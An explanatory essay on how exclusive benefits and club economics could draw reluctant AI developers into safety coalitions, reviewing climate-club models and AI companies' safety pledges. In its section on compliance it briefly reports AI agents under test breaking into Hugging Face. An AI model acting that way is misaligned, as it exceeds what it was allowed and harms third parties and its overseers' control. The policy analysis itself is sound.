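# Membership benefits that could draw reluctant AI developers into safety coalitions

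## Why would an AI developer stay out of a safety coalition?

A safety coalition is a group of AI developers that accept shared safety or security obligations, by public pledge, by contract or through a government programme. The members that matter most are frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the current limit of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the best-known American ones. A holdout is a developer that could join a coalition but has declined or keeps putting it off. It avoids the burden of the rules and still gets much of the safety that members' restraint and spending produce, which economists call free-riding.

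One proposed remedy is to give members benefits that outsiders cannot get, such as early warning of cyberattacks or cheaper insurance. Whether that works depends a good deal on why the developer stayed out.

### What members agree to, and what it costs them

Some obligations are light, such as those in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary document that six US companies signed in September 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) proposes heavier obligations. Developers would test their models and publish a summary of the results, explain publicly how they evaluate catastrophic risks, and engage at least one independent evaluator. According to the news site The Decoder, the proposal includes a risk report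 at least every six months, notice of serious security incidents within 15 days, and security requirements for model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it).

The heaviest obligations limit capability itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes legislation that would slow the frontier as a whole and include speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. A coalition could write many of the same duties into a contract.

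In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, gave an early account of what developers give up by taking on such duties. A careful developer spends money on data, testing and research into social effects. It also takes longer, so it may lose the advantages of being first, such as customers who are reluctant to switch and early access to scarce hardware and talent. Some products perform worse when made safe, for example when a self-driving car is limited to lower speeds. Others never reach the market, so the developer loses the revenue.

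Lost time is probably now the biggest drawback on that list. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps build the next generation of AI. If so, a developer that delays by a month falls further behind than it would have in 2019.

A developer may also stay out to protect its trade secrets. The same essay proposes that every frontier developer admit a team of outside evaluators with "ongoing, employee-like access", who would examine training processes as well as finished models. Those processes are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else, so at least one company evidently finds the exposure acceptable. Amodei also says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission. A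 chief executive has obvious reasons to describe the company that way, but a rival would still take the claim as a warning that membership might require similar sacrifices.

### Why safety reaches outsiders too

Two questions sort goods into four kinds. Does one party's use leave less for everyone else? And can the supplier keep people out?

| Kind of good | Does use leave less for others? | Can outsiders be shut out? | Everyday example | AI example |
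|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private good | Yes | Yes | A sandwich | An AI chip |
| Common good | Yes | No | Fish in the open ocean | Public trust in AI, which one careless developer can use up for all |
| Club good | No | Yes, at reasonable cost | A subscription television channel | A threat-warning service for members only |
| Public good | No | No | Street lighting | A lower chance of an AI catastrophe |

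*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) explains why markets may supply too little AI safety. A company pays for its own safety work but can't fully capture the benefits, which are a public good. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds the same pattern in emergency preparation. Too few companies invest in a shared plan for responding to an AI accident, because it is expensive for those who build it and its benefits are spread thinly across everyone.

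A developer can benefit from a coalition's safety work without joining. Once a member publishes a better method for testing a model or controlling its behaviour, a non-member can copy it. Non-members also benefit when members prevent accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) draws the comparison with Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania. An AI accident on that scale could make the public lose trust in the whole industry, so members who prevent one protect non-members' sales as well as their own. Much of the damage would also cost developers nothing, because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, many potential harms from AI fall on third parties.

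Not knowing what to do explains only part of the shortfall. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives to use them. This is expert judgment rather than measurement, but it fits the free-rider account.

How much damage a holdout does depends on how individual efforts combine. For some problems, one success is enough. If a single laboratory discovers a reliable way to prove that a program is safe, everyone can use it, and it hardly matters who stayed out of the coalition. Other problems depend on the weakest link. Blomquist and colleagues compare these to disease control, where an outbreak in one place can cross every border. If five developers refuse to release a model that could help someone build a biological weapon and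 a sixth releases one, the five refusals achieve very little. Such a holdout destroys the benefit that others produce, so it does not quite fit the usual picture of a free-rider, who only enjoys that benefit. It also weakens the members' own reason to contribute.

Safety may be open to all, but suppliers can withhold some of the tools and resources that produce it. A coalition could offer these as exclusive benefits, which a developer gets only by joining and loses if it leaves or is expelled.

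### The fear of falling behind

Free-riding explains why a company might contribute little, but not why companies whose leaders say they want more caution also hold back. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the signatories, who included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, said no laboratory could risk slowing down alone.

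Seven years earlier, Askell and colleagues had described how competition can push AI developers to cut safety spending. If one company cuts its spending to move faster, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, so the others have a reason to cut too. If they do, all of them end up roughly where they started, with riskier products. Drug companies also gain from being first, but they do not race to the bottom in this way. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and the market have made drug companies pay for their safety failures. AI developers pay for much less of the harm they might cause.

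The paper reduces the choice to one inequality. Let *p* be the probability, in a company's own estimate, that its rival will be careful. Let *a* be the company's payoff if both are careful, *b* if it is careful alone, *c* if it cuts corners while the rival is careful, and *d* if both cut corners. Being careful is the rational choice when

*p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p*·*c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*

If, for illustration, *a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 4 and *d* = 1, the left side is 3*p* and the right side is 3*p* + 1. Cutting corners is better by 1 however much the company trusts its rival, so only a payment worth more than 1 would change its mind. If *a* is 5 instead, the company does best when everyone is careful. The left side becomes 5*p*, and being careful is better once *p* exceeds one half, so the company needs confidence in its rival more than it needs money.

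Public statements are not enough to tell which position a real developer is in, because a company in either position would say that it favours slowing down together but cannot do so alone.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race over time between two firms. Each firm chooses a speed of development between zero and one, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, also between zero and one. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If both firms race at full speed, profits grow at α − β. If both keep pace with safety research, profits grow more slowly, at *g*(α − β). When both firms start with capability equal to the level of safety, racing is worse for them than keeping pace only if the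 effective rate of disaster exceeds the difference between these growth rates, (1 − *g*)(α − β).

Suppose that α − β is 20% a year and *g* is one half. Two profit-seeking firms would then both prefer to race if the disaster rate were below a threshold of about 10% a year. That threshold is alarming for anyone outside the firms, and it arises because the model counts only lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint becomes easier if the firms also care about harm to society.

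They find that racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either can be stable, and the outcome depends heavily on what each firm expects of the other. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest systems for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Rivals may therefore most need a developer to disclose its newest systems before they will slow down, even though this may be the disclosure it is most reluctant to make.

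All of this assumes that being ahead is an advantage. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that latecomers sometimes do better by copying the leader's research and learning from its mistakes. The fear of falling behind is a weaker reason to stay out of a coalition when catching up is easy.

### Four reasons to refuse

A developer may decide that the benefits of membership don't justify the constraints, and refuse to join even if every rival did. The coalition can respond by increasing the benefits or lightening the duties. Small developers are more likely to be in this position because a risk report every six months and an outside evaluator take a larger share of a small budget.

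Another developer would accept the same duties if its rivals did. A coalition can offer this company an agreement that takes effect only once named competitors have signed, and back it with inspection. A membership benefit also helps by reducing the confidence required. In the example where *a* = 5, a benefit worth half a unit lowers the necessary *p* from one half to one quarter. It is harder to reassure a developer whose rival is beyond the coalition's reach. Axios reports that American laboratories and policymakers fear a unilateral slowdown would give China the lead in AI, and a promise from another Californian company does not reduce that risk.

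Unlike other objections, objections of principle may grow stronger when the benefits of membership increase. Fudenberg and Koh note that some critics of government intervention warn it could mainly protect established companies and their profits. A developer who believes this will see special privileges for members as proof. Changing the rules, or who writes them, might persuade such a developer to join.

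Other companies stay out because their business model is incompatible with the obligations. The clearest case is a developer that releases its model weights for anyone to download. It cannot promise to keep the weights secure or to withdraw the model if a danger is discovered later. To comply, it would have to stop releasing weights, and few benefits would justify that change. A coalition that wants such a developer as a member would do better to set obligations it can meet, such as thorough testing before release.

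Developers that stay out probably have several of these reasons at once, and the one they give in public may not be the main one. A company that finds testing too expensive, for example, has an incentive to say it objects on principle. One way to check a stated reason is to remove the obstacle it names. If a developer says it is staying out because its rivals haven't joined, and then turns down an agreement that binds it only if those rivals sign, it has some other reason.

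### Rewards and penalties

A reward makes members better off and leaves outsiders where they were, while a penalty makes outsiders worse off. For example, an insurer's discount for drivers who take a safety course is a reward, while a state's refusal to license anyone who skips the course is a penalty. Rewarding each new member takes resources, whereas a penalty that everybody avoids takes few beyond those needed to enforce it.

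Membership is hardly voluntary once a company needs its benefits to do business. If the insurer's discount grew so large that only people who took the course could afford to drive, the course would effectively be compulsory. Joining a coalition would be too, for an AI developer whose main customers bought only from members.

Competition makes it even harder to distinguish rewards for members from penalties for holdouts. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm's profit falls as its rival's capability rises, so anything that makes members more capable hurts a holdout, even if nobody has taken anything away from it. Priority access to scarce chips, for example, rewards a member but comes close to penalizing the company behind it in the queue. Benefits of this kind give developers the strongest incentive to join, but they hurt developers that cannot comply as much as those that refuse to.

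### Three tests for a membership benefit

A developer has no reason to join a coalition for a benefit it can get as an outsider, for example by reading a published paper a few weeks after members receive the same information. The coalition must also be able to withdraw the benefit. Otherwise, a developer could join, collect it and leave.

Developers differ in how much they value a given membership benefit. Funding matters less to a firm with ample funds than to one short of money, and a security service matters little to a firm that already has a better one.

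A membership benefit has to be worth more to a developer than the developer thinks the particular duty attached to it would cost. If a benefit is worth $20 million a year to a company that loses $100 million for each month of delay, it could offset a good deal of testing and paperwork, but no more than about six days of delay a year.

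## How does a club make membership pay?

Economists have studied how clubs make membership worthwhile, first with shared swimming pools and later with climate treaties, which nobody can force governments to join. Their work points to two conditions. A member has to be better off joining than staying out (the participation condition), and better off keeping the rules than secretly breaking them (the compliance condition).

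### Clubs and selective incentives

The American economist James Buchanan set out the theory in a 1965 article, "An Economic Theory of Clubs". His example was a swimming pool, shared by people who would like to swim but don't want a pool of their own. Essential Scholars' *Essential James Buchanan* (2023) explains that such shared goods become congested if too many people join, which is one reason most clubs limit membership.

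According to Marciano's *James Buchanan* (2021), the members of a club in Buchanan's theory admit newcomers until the gain from sharing the cost with one more person equals the loss from extra crowding. They must also be able to keep out people who don't pay, because few will share the cost of something that others can enjoy free. Buchanan thought each member's share should depend on what membership was worth to that member, rather than be the same for everyone.

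Some of the benefits that a coalition could offer AI developers shrink quickly as more developers join. Expert testers, for example, have limited time, and each new member leaves less of it for the others.

People join a swimming club to use its pool, which is the reason the club exists. A safety coalition cannot attract members with safety in the same way, so it needs to offer another benefit that it can withhold from outsiders.

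In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that a large group will not act in its common interest, even if every member agrees on the goal, unless something rewards those who contribute or punishes those who don't. He called this reward or punishment a selective incentive. It has to be worth more to each member than that member's share of the cost.

Small groups are less predictable. Sometimes one member gains so much from the common goal that it will supply everything needed to reach it. In other groups nobody gains that much, but the group is small enough that members notice when one of them stops contributing. Olson thought these groups could as easily succeed as fail. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so under his theory they might cooperate without any exclusive benefit.

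### Why voluntary treaties stay small

No third party can enforce a treaty between countries, so the treaty has to enforce itself. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concluded from two models that such treaties do little when many countries share a resource. Dutta and Mateen (2025), in *Climate Clubs, Participation and Efficiency*, summarize the argument.

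Suppose each unit of pollution a country cuts is worth 1 to every country, and cutting *q* units costs the country *q*²/2. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit, because each further unit would cost it more than it gains. A club of *K* countries counts the gains to all its members, so each member cuts *K* units.

Now suppose that one member considers leaving. Its costs would fall from *K*²/2 to 1/2. It would cut *K* − 1 fewer units itself, and each of the *K* − 1 remaining members would cut one unit fewer because the club had shrunk. The total cut would therefore fall by 2(*K* − 1), and the member should stay only if

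2(*K* − 1) ≥ (*K*² − 1)/2

This holds only when the club has three or fewer members (*K* ≤ 3). In a club of ten, a member that left would save 49.5 and lose 18, so it would gain by leaving. The limit is three no matter how many countries are outside the club.

Clubs fall apart in this model because leaving becomes more attractive as a club grows. Each member has to do more, while a member that leaves still benefits from most of what the others do. Members could threaten to abandon the treaty if anyone left, but they would then lose its benefits too. A threat to take away something unrelated to the treaty would be more believable.

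### Nordhaus's climate club

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) proposed using trade to make membership pay. Each member commits to a minimum carbon price (a charge for every ton of carbon dioxide emitted) and puts a tariff on all imports from countries outside the club. The tariff is the same for every product, regardless of how much carbon went into making it, because a duty based on carbon content would miss most emissions. The United States, for example, exports less than 1% of the electricity it generates, so such a duty would hardly affect its coal-fired power stations.

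Nordhaus modeled 15 regions, each a single country or a group of countries. He paired each of four carbon prices with eleven tariff rates, from 0% to 10%. For each of the 44 combinations, he looked for a stable coalition, one that no region or group of regions could do better by joining or leaving.

His worked example concerns the United States, with a carbon price of $25 and all other high-income countries already in the club. Without a tariff, joining would raise American spending on emission cuts from $0.3 billion to $11.9 billion a year but reduce the country's own climate damage by only $3.4 billion, leaving it $8.2 billion a year worse off. With a 4% tariff, the United States would lose $15.6 billion a year in trade if it stayed out and gain $36.7 billion if it joined, because it would then collect tariffs from the remaining outsiders. Overall, joining would leave it $44.1 billion a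 year better off than staying out.

These are some of the results for all 15 regions:

| Carbon price per ton | Tariff on outsiders | Regions that join |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | 0% | None |
| $12.50 | 2% or more | All 15 |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | 2% or more | All 15 |
| $50 | 2% | About 3, with no stable membership |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | About 4, with no stable membership |
| $100 | 10% | Fewer than 15 |

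Nordhaus also started the model with the countries that had binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty with no penalty for staying out. The coalition collapsed in every simulation.

The results for a $100 target carbon price matter most for a coalition that wants to impose heavy obligations. A large country acting in its own interest might choose a carbon price of $2.50 when the right price for the world is $25, and $10 when it is $100. Joining therefore means raising its price by $22.50 in the first case and $90 in the second, and the cost of cutting emissions climbs steeply as the price rises. The tariff it would avoid by joining is no larger in the second case. At medium tariff rates, so many regions stayed out of the $100 club that the average global carbon price was lower than with a $50 target. An AI coalition that demands very costly restraint in return for a modest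 benefit could likewise produce less safety than one that asks for thorough testing.

Nordhaus made two large assumptions: that countries would change trade law to allow the tariffs and that nobody would retaliate. He presented the results as an extended example rather than a treaty proposal. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, had already warned that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy.

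### Growing from a few members

Tariffs work best when most of the world is already in the club. Iverson (2024), in *Tiered Climate Clubs*, lists the problems with a small club. Outsiders may retaliate, production may move to countries without a carbon price, and members make expensive emissions cuts at home while cheaper ones elsewhere go unused.

His solution is to ask less of outsiders, who can avoid the tariff by adopting a fixed fraction of the members' average carbon price. In his model, an ordinary club of the United States and the European Union raises worldwide emission cuts from 7% of the ideal level to 9%. With the lighter terms for outsiders, the same two members raise them to 32%. A safety coalition could similarly offer part of its benefits to developers that accept testing but refuse limits on speed.

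Hovi, Sprinz, Sælen and Underdal simulated how a climate club might grow from a few enthusiastic founders. Their model covers 140 countries and the European Union. Members spend 1% of national income on cutting emissions, and every country except the founders joins only if it gains by doing so. The club can attract new members by offering preferential access to one another's markets, which becomes more valuable as the club grows. Members can also make conditional commitments, promising to cut their own emissions further if a particular outsider joins.

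Conditional commitments on their own achieved little, bringing in a new member in only two cases, both times China. Market access did better, but the result depended heavily on who founded the club. When access was set at a level worth about 0.6% of national income in a club of just the United States and the European Union, a club founded by the European Union attracted China, India and Indonesia, while clubs founded by groups of large emerging economies attracted nobody. Combining this level of access with conditional commitments expanded the club to cover about 80% of world emissions, whoever founded it. This is probably because market access covers most of an outsider's costs and the promise of further cuts makes up the rest.

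The simulations assume that countries always keep their promises, so they show what a club could do in fairly favourable conditions. Even so, conditional commitments may suit competing companies better than countries. If a developer offers to test its models for eight weeks instead of four once a named rival joins, the rival gets a slower competitor as well as a safer one. Slowing down also makes the offer a bigger sacrifice for the developer.

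### What real climate clubs have done

No country has put Nordhaus's idea into practice. *Climate club politics* (Unger, 2026) reviewed 136 publications and found no climate club that imposes tariffs on outsiders. Most existing clubs resemble technical forums or discussion clubs. They share knowledge, draw attention to neglected problems and help governments write policy.

Climate alliances often make weak commitments. One study in Unger's review looked at 93 of them and found that concrete goals were rare. Another found that most members of the Powering Past Coal Alliance either had no coal power when they joined or had already got rid of most of it. Under the Global Methane Pledge, 160 countries agreed to a collective target to cut methane emissions by 30% by 2030, but four years later only a few had concrete plans to do so.

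Defenders of the theory can answer that these clubs never tried what the economists recommended. Hovi and his co-authors observed that existing clubs offered no exclusive benefits and did not promise deeper emissions cuts in return for new members. Unger agrees that clubs which ignored the recommendations were never likely to produce the promised results. This defence is fair, but it leaves the theory untested. She also thinks that strong penalties and rewards are missing because they are politically difficult, and a safety coalition could face the same difficulty. The United States and the European Union came close to a real penalty between 2021 and 2024, when they negotiated a tax on imports of high-emission steel, but they never concluded the agreement.

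The coal alliance shows how a coalition can gain members without changing much. If the developers that sign up for a safety test already run it, the coalition may collect many signatures and have almost no effect.

### When does joining pay?

For an AI developer, the participation condition is:

exclusive benefit ≥ cost of the constraints + competitive loss to outsiders

The competitive loss is the business that a member loses to rivals that don't follow the rules. The condition leaves out the general gain in safety because a developer gets most of it whether or not it joins. Strictly, the small part that depends on the developer joining belongs on the left side of the condition. In Nordhaus's American example, the corresponding part was worth $3.4 billion, compared with extra costs of $11.6 billion.

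In a hypothetical example with three developers, the constraints of membership cost A $40 million a year, B $70 million and C $100 million. Each member also loses $15 million a year for every rival that stays outside. If A joined alone, it would need a benefit worth $70 million a year (40 + 15 + 15) to break even.

| Benefit offered to each member | Who joins | What the next developer would need |
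|---|---|---|
| 75 | A | B would need 70 + 15 = 85 |
| 90 | A and B | C would need 100 |
| 100 or more | A, B and C | |

If every member receives the same benefit, the club must set it high enough to attract the most reluctant developer. Raising the benefit from 90 to 100 per member brings in C, but it increases the total from 180 to 300, so C's membership costs an extra 120. A now receives 100 for accepting constraints that cost it 40, and the three members together receive 90 more than their constraints cost.

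The overpayment matters when the benefit is money or testers' time, but giving a security bulletin to A as well as C takes almost no extra money or time.

The coalition could instead follow Buchanan and give each member different benefits, worth 40 to A, 70 to B and 100 to C. It would then have to know their costs, and A has an incentive to claim that its costs are 100 too. The economist Paul Samuelson raised this objection to voluntary payment for public goods in 1954, as Marciano recounts. Individual terms also encourage members to keep renegotiating. In Nordhaus's example, three parties agree to take 100 each, until two notice that they could take 110 each and leave the third with 80. He excluded side payments from his model for this reason.

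Existing members may be willing to help the last holdout join. With the benefit at 90, C needs 10 more to join, and A and B each lose 15 while it stays out. If A and B each gave C 5, C would have enough to join, and A and B would each still be 10 better off. This would take much less than raising the benefit for all three.

Another approach is a minimum-participation clause, under which an agreement takes effect only when a certain number of parties, or certain named ones, have joined. If all three developers must join, A no longer risks being the only one bound by the rules, and the benefit it requires falls from 70 to 40. B's falls from 85 to 70. The clause doesn't lower the benefit required by C, the last to join, which still needs 100.

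It also gives C a veto. Olson pointed out that when an agreement needs everyone, any single holdout has extraordinary bargaining power and may be able to demand most of the gain. Since every party can try this, they may never agree.

A lower threshold can make each existing member necessary without giving every outsider a veto. Dutta and Mateen study a climate club whose members pay outsiders to cut emissions, but only while the club has at least a certain number of members. When the club is exactly at that threshold, any member that leaves ends the payments and loses the cuts they paid for. In their model, this can sustain a club of half the world's countries instead of three.

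### When does keeping the rules pay?

A developer could join a safety coalition and collect the benefit while secretly breaking its safety rules. Barrett argued in a 2008 article that a climate treaty must enforce compliance as well as participation, and the same is true of a safety coalition.

Let *c* be the amount that a developer saves by breaking the rules and *p* the probability that the coalition finds out and withdraws the benefit. On average, a developer that cheats gains *c* and loses *p* times the benefit. Keeping the rules pays only if

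exclusive benefit ≥ *c*/*p*

If C would save 100 by cheating and has a one-in-two chance of being caught, the benefit must be at least 200 to deter it, twice what it took to get C to join. At the same odds, A needs 80 and B needs 140. A benefit of 100 would therefore persuade all three developers to sign, but only A would keep the rules.

Better inspection reduces the benefit required. If the chance of catching C rises to four in five, a benefit of 125 is enough. If it falls to one in ten, the coalition needs to offer 1,000. Duties that cost little and are easy to check, such as publishing a risk report, need only small benefits. A promise to slow down secret internal research needs a large one, because breaking it could save a lot of money and outsiders would struggle to notice. A coalition that wants such a promise may get more from spending on inspectors than from increasing the benefit.

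The formula treats a breach as a gamble over a single year. If a developer that cheats loses the benefit for several years, a smaller annual benefit is enough. The benefit must be larger if cheating gives the developer a lead that it keeps after expulsion. The formula also assumes that the coalition will carry out its threat to expel cheaters.

### Do the lessons for countries apply to companies?

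In Nordhaus's club, members penalize outsiders with a small tariff, and they profit from it because it lets them trade on better terms. The penalty also grows with the club, since each new member adds another market where outsiders face the tariff.

AI developers cannot impose tariffs on outsiders as countries can. They can share research or security information with one another, but other organisations control most of the valuable benefits. Governments award contracts, insurers set premiums, and chip suppliers control access to chips, which is perhaps the closest equivalent to market access. These organisations would usually have to pay to reward members or give up business to exclude outsiders. Many of their benefits would also not grow with the club. For example, a fixed budget for government contracts is worth less to each member as more developers join. Shared threat information does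 become more valuable as the club grows, if every new member adds its own reports.

Competition between the members creates another difference. Olson observed that when companies lobby for lower taxes, every extra supporter helps. When the same companies restrict output to raise prices, they want fewer rivals but need all the remaining ones to cooperate, because a single outsider can expand and take their customers. An agreement to test models is closer to lobbying, while an agreement to slow development looks more like restricting output, so one capable holdout could do much more damage to it. Members may also be tempted to use the rules to keep competitors out, which a club of countries fighting climate change has less reason to do.

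The small number of frontier developers is partly an advantage for a safety coalition. In Dutta and Mateen's basic model, a three-member club achieves about 1% of the ideal emission cuts in a world of 100 countries, but a third of them in a world of six. If AI safety worked in the same way, even a small coalition of developers could achieve a good deal.

That comparison is too favourable for two reasons. First, the model adds everyone's efforts together, whereas some AI risks depend on the least careful developer. Second, a club of every country would consider all the damage from climate change, but much of the harm from AI would fall on people outside a club of developers. Even perfect cooperation among developers could therefore produce less safety than society wants.

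Small numbers also make it harder to exclude anyone. Iverson cites research on whether the European Union and China could use trade sanctions to force the United States back into the Paris climate agreement. The researchers concluded that the United States might be "too big to punish". A government that depends on one developer's models is in a similar position. If switching to another supplier would cost it $50 million a year, the developer will doubt the threat of exclusion unless it thinks the government values the rules at more than that.

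A government can make its threat to withdraw benefits more believable by keeping a second supplier ready, or by withdrawing them in stages so that one breach doesn't end the whole relationship. It could also write the penalty into the contract, although officials who badly need the product may find a way to waive it. An insurer is better placed to penalize a developer that fails an inspection, because raising the premium brings in more money for the extra risk. Security warnings are harder to withhold, because cutting off an expelled developer would make its model weights easier to steal, and the thief could endanger everyone.

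## Which companies have joined safety pledges, and did they keep them?

Voluntary pledges are the closest thing to a safety coalition that most AI companies have joined. Of the five major pledges since July 2023, only the European Union's code of practice gives signatories a legal advantage.

| Pledge | Who signed | Leading developers missing | What signing offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments (2023) | July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI. September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI. July 2024: Apple | xAI | Public endorsement |
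| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (May 2024) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu.ai. Later: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia | Apple | Public endorsement |
| EU general-purpose AI code of practice (2025) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and others; xAI signed one chapter of three | Meta | A simpler way to show compliance with EU law |
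| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (29 September 2026) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Amazon, Microsoft | Regular meetings to set industry standards |
| Paris Call (9 November 2026) | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia | Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI | Nothing specific |

Meta and xAI publicly explained their objections to the EU code. The reasons for the other absences are unknown, and some of these companies may never have been invited.

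### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments made eight promises. They would test models for dangerous abilities before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, and let outsiders report flaws. They would also help people recognize AI-generated content, publish what their models could and could not do, study AI's risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

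These duties were fairly light. Promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 and the others then on the market. Companies faced no penalty for breaking a promise and received no money, contracts or legal protection for making one. xAI may have missed the first signing because it had announced itself only nine days earlier, but it could have joined with the second group in September.

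The Seoul commitments went further. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to define what level of risk the company considered intolerable and what it would do as a model approached that level. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

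On paper, this is one of the most demanding duties in any of the five pledges, but each company sets its own limit and judges for itself whether a model has crossed it. That probably helps explain why 20 companies signed, including xAI, Mistral and three Chinese developers.

### Did companies keep those promises?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) used a detailed rubric to score all 16 signatories on the eight promises of 2023. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on that promise, so the other five averaged about 54%.

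The researchers could give credit only for what companies had made public, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights.

A high score can also be misleading. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about model security months earlier. According to company emails seen by the newspaper, executives had called for faster testing, which then went ahead without proper security checks. A study of public disclosures could hardly have detected these problems.

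Wang and her co-authors also did not score companies that had not signed, so their results cannot show whether signing changed what any company did.

The main Seoul promise is easier to check, because a company either published a framework or did not. In December 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies. All twelve were among the 20 Seoul signatories, so eight signatories, including Mistral and IBM, had no published policy ten months after the deadline. Some of the eight may have thought the promise did not apply to them because they had no frontier model.

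xAI published a draft in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months. It released that version in August.

The twelve published frameworks scored between 8% and 35% in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which assessed them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. A company that copied the best practice from every other framework would have scored only 52%. The criteria were much stricter than the Seoul text, so a company could fully keep its promise and still score badly. The scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do.

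The wording of the pledges leaves room for disputes over individual models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report, then published a short one in April. That August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them, and there was no agreed judge to settle the dispute.

At least one recent case shows the kind of restraint that the Seoul companies promised. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the White House signing in September 2026, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. OpenAI was already under heavy pressure after the Hugging Face break-in, so it is unclear whether the Seoul promise influenced the decision.

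### The EU code and its legal benefit

The EU's AI Act legally binds every company that sells a general-purpose AI model in the EU. Developers must document their models and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these requirements. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

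A company that refuses to sign therefore keeps its legal duties. It loses an easier way of showing that it has met them. The AI Act and the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 create these differences:

| | Signatory | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Showing compliance | Follows the measures in the code | Must show that its own measures are adequate, for example by comparing them with the code |
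| Supervision | The Commission concentrates on whether the company is following the code | The company may receive more requests for information and for access to its models |
| Fines | The Commission takes the company's commitments into account when it sets the amount | No equivalent credit |
| First year, to August 2026 | The Commission treated incomplete compliance with the code as good faith | No equivalent assurance |

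Signatories may also gain some influence. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* reported that the companies signing the code had been invited to join a task force on implementing it.

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of €150 billion could owe up to €4.5 billion. Suppose it sees a 2% chance each year of a €1 billion fine and expects signing to cut the fine by a quarter. Signing would then be worth €5 million a year, plus savings on lawyers and paperwork. That could pay for some extra testing, but it would be far less than the cost of delaying an important model by a month.

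The benefit is only partly exclusive, because a company that hasn't signed the code can adopt the same measures and use them as evidence that it complies. It is also temporary. The EU plans formal technical standards, and any company that follows them will be legally presumed to comply. Signing the code will matter much less once those standards are in place.

Meta was the only leading developer to refuse the whole code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The Commission's main argument for signing was legal certainty, so Meta was disputing the benefit of the code as well as objecting to its demands. If Kaplan was right about the extra measures, refusing was a reasonable choice, because Meta would face more questions from the regulator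 but have fewer duties.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright rules were an overreach. It must therefore show in some other way that it meets the law's requirements on transparency and copyright.

xAI accepted the chapter with the heaviest safety duties and rejected two that deal largely with paperwork and training data. For a company that depends on huge amounts of text and images from the internet, copyright rules may cost more than safety tests. The option to sign one chapter kept xAI partly inside, much as Iverson's lighter terms are meant to do for countries outside a climate club.

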